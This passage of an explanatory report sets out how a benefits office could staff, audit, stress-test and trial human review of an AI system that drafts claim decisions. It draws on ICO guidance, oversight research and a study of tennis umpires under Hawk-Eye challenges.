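Jarmak recommends that an AI system asking for human help name the outcome at stake, ask a question that someone can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one and explain why the system cannot decide. Most of this would also suit a note to the arbitrator, but a recommendation could sway the arbitrator. The note therefore leaves it out and gives both reviewers' reasons without their names.

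Any reviewer can move a case to a higher tier. A reviewer who sees the same mistake three times in a week reports it to the system's owner, who can stop the AI from drafting that type of decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns and can redesign or retrain the system, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. When they applied their planning template to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. The benefits office therefore names one person for each kind of oversight and holds both reviewers fully responsible for their own verdicts.

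The ICO expects organisations to have a process for redoing a "rogue" reviewer's decisions. If the office in this example discovered that a reviewer had spent a whole quarter approving medium-stakes drafts without reading them, it would have to recheck about 740 cases, which would take 74 hours.

### If the volume doubles

Suppose the office starts handling 10,000 drafts a week with the same mix of stakes.

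| | 5,000 drafts | 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes reviews | 100 hours | 200 hours |
| Medium-stakes reviews | 80 hours | 160 hours |
| Low-stakes audit | 25 hours | 25 hours |
| Disagreements | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Total | 215 hours | 405 hours |
| Reviewers needed | 14 | 26 |

The audit can stay the same size, because the total number of outputs hardly affects its precision. If the office doubled the audit as well, the work would total 430 hours and the office would need 27 reviewers.

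The existing 14 reviewers have 280 scheduled hours a week, so even with no slack the backlog would grow by 125 hours a week. Dropping the second review of high-stakes outputs would save 100 hours of reviewing and 20 hours of handling disagreements, but the remaining 285 hours of work would still be more than the team has time for.

Until it has trained more reviewers, the office has to limit how many medium- and high-stakes drafts the AI produces and have caseworkers decide the other cases. Reviewers should check new awards before proposed stops, because a claimant waiting for a new award gets no benefit payments, while one whose benefit the AI proposes to stop is still being paid. However, delaying a justified stop can leave the claimant with a larger overpayment to return.

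If the extra 5,000 drafts are all low-stakes, the office needs no more reviewers, but about twice as many faulty letters will go out. Managers under pressure will be tempted to reclassify medium-stakes drafts as low-stakes, so only the person responsible for compliance can change the tiers.

### If an audit fails

The ICO expects organisations to document the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. This office draws its 300 low-stakes outputs at random each week, aims for an error rate of 1% or less, and treats eight or more errors as a failure. The audit will fail in about 1% of weeks if the true error rate is 1%, and in about two weeks out of three if it is 3%.

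After a failure, the office cannot review all 4,000 low-stakes drafts. At five minutes each, that would take 333 hours, more than the whole team has, so the office needs a narrower response. If seven of eight errors are wrong dates in appointment letters, the office can go back to its old standard letter for appointments, correct the letters it has already sent, and add software that checks each date against the calendar. Jarmak's list of possible responses also includes recalibrating the system and restricting what it handles.

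The ICO suggests having a fallback like the standard letter ready, and agreeing how long it can be used while developers repair the system. This is particularly important for high-stakes decisions. If the AI became unusable, caseworkers would need 200 hours to write all 200 themselves. An office that has used its savings to cut caseworkers may not be able to do that.

### What to measure, and how people could game it

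| Measure | How someone could game it | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | Share the answers, or reject anything odd | False alarms on correct test cases |
| Override rate | Reject drafts over trivial wording | The logged reasons, and whether the outcome changed |
| Time per case | Leave the file open while doing something else | Which documents the reviewer opened |
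| Disagreement rate | Confer with the partner before answering | Answers on high-stakes test cases |
| Age of the oldest case | Rush, or move cases to a lower tier | Catch rate, and the share of drafts in each tier |
| Audit error rate | Classify real errors as matters of opinion | A second auditor's view of a random sample |
| Successful appeals | Make appealing harder | The number of appeals, and the wording of letters |

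The ICO expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them, but approvals need checking too. In 2019 it wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The ten blind second reviews each week can reveal both careless approvals and false alarms, because the office draws them at random from all medium-stakes cases, including rejected ones.

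Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. The office therefore sets no individual speed targets. It publishes waiting times for the whole team and treats a long queue as a reason to add reviewers or reduce the number of drafts.

### Whether monitoring distorts judgement

People who know that someone may correct them could start avoiding embarrassing mistakes instead of harmful ones. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues found evidence of this in professional tennis (*Human Responses to AI Oversight*, 2024). From 2006, players at top tournaments could challenge an umpire's call, and Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking camera system, decided the challenge. Hawk-Eye had already been recording matches, so the researchers could compare umpires' mistakes before and after players could challenge calls.

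On balls within 100 mm of the line, umpires made 8% fewer mistakes once players could challenge calls. But on balls that landed up to 20 mm out, mistakes rose by 34%, because umpires called more close balls in. Wrongly calling a ball out had become the more embarrassing error, because it stops the point. If Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the umpire has to choose between replaying the point and awarding it, often in front of angry players and spectators. Almog and colleagues estimate that umpires cared 37% more about this kind of mistake after challenges were introduced.

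A reviewer in the benefits office could react the same way. If managers only ever mention missed errors, the safest response is to reject more drafts, and claimants will wait longer for correct awards. The effect could be stronger than in tennis, because the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess umpires during the period studied. It could also be weaker, because a crowd saw the umpires' mistakes, while a reviewer can receive feedback in private. Almog and colleagues caution that people may respond differently to being checked by humans and by AI.

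The umpires became more accurate overall, so the study is a weak argument against monitoring, but it is a reason to decide how much each kind of mistake matters and to give reviewers feedback on both. The office should watch the false alarm rate closely during the first months of testing and change the feedback if the rate rises.

### Testing the scheme before launch

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that most research showed people could not reliably oversee algorithms, and that assuming they could gave governments a false sense of security. The breast screening trials show that people and software can work well together when the combination is carefully designed. Nobody can tell from a written plan alone whether the benefits office's scheme will work well or only give a false sense of security.

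Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether human oversight works. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that reviewers have had training and that a stop button exists, but not that anyone catches errors. An empirical test measures whether reviewers detect faulty outputs and intervene correctly, but it takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply elsewhere. They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. This is too lenient for a benefits office, because a scheme could pass every item on the checklist even if reviewers caught only 10% of faulty outputs. The checklist works better as a quick first step, to find missing training or a broken stop button before the empirical test begins.

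For the main test, the office runs the scheme for four weeks without letting it affect anyone. Caseworkers decide real claims as before, while the AI drafts decisions on the same claims and the reviewers review the drafts. Where the results differ, a panel decides which was right without knowing where each came from. The panel also examines a random sample of cases where the results match, because both could be wrong.

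The trial takes about 900 reviewer hours. If 10% of high-stakes drafts are wrong, it will include about 80 real errors, enough to estimate the first reviewers' catch rate to within about 9 percentage points. The office can also randomly assign half of the second reviewers to see the AI's draft first. The office will then know whether reviewers catch more errors when they judge before seeing the draft, and whether 15 minutes is realistic.

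Langer and colleagues point out that an organisation without concrete standards can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible. The office should therefore write down its pass marks before the trial. It might require each reviewer to catch at least 75% of high-stakes errors, and the whole scheme to make fewer serious mistakes than the caseworkers do now. Fairness is harder to test because it has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so the office has to choose which differences between groups of claimants it will measure.

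The trial should also test the scheme under difficult conditions. For two days, the office could double the number of drafts and see whether reviewers speed up or report the problem. It could also make the AI's drafts gradually worse and record how long the team takes to notice, since most people in the heart-sound experiment did not notice. Finally, it could ask a reviewer to report a serious fault late on a Friday, then time how long someone takes to stop the system.

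An outsider should examine the plan and the results. Canada requires peer review for federal automation projects rated level 2 or higher on its four-level impact scale, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

Langer and colleagues note that it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat such tests. This office already gets weekly evidence from seeded items and audits, so it can save a full trial for major changes, such as a new AI model or a new benefit. For smaller changes, such as revised instructions or several new reviewers, a few hundred stored cases with known answers should be enough.
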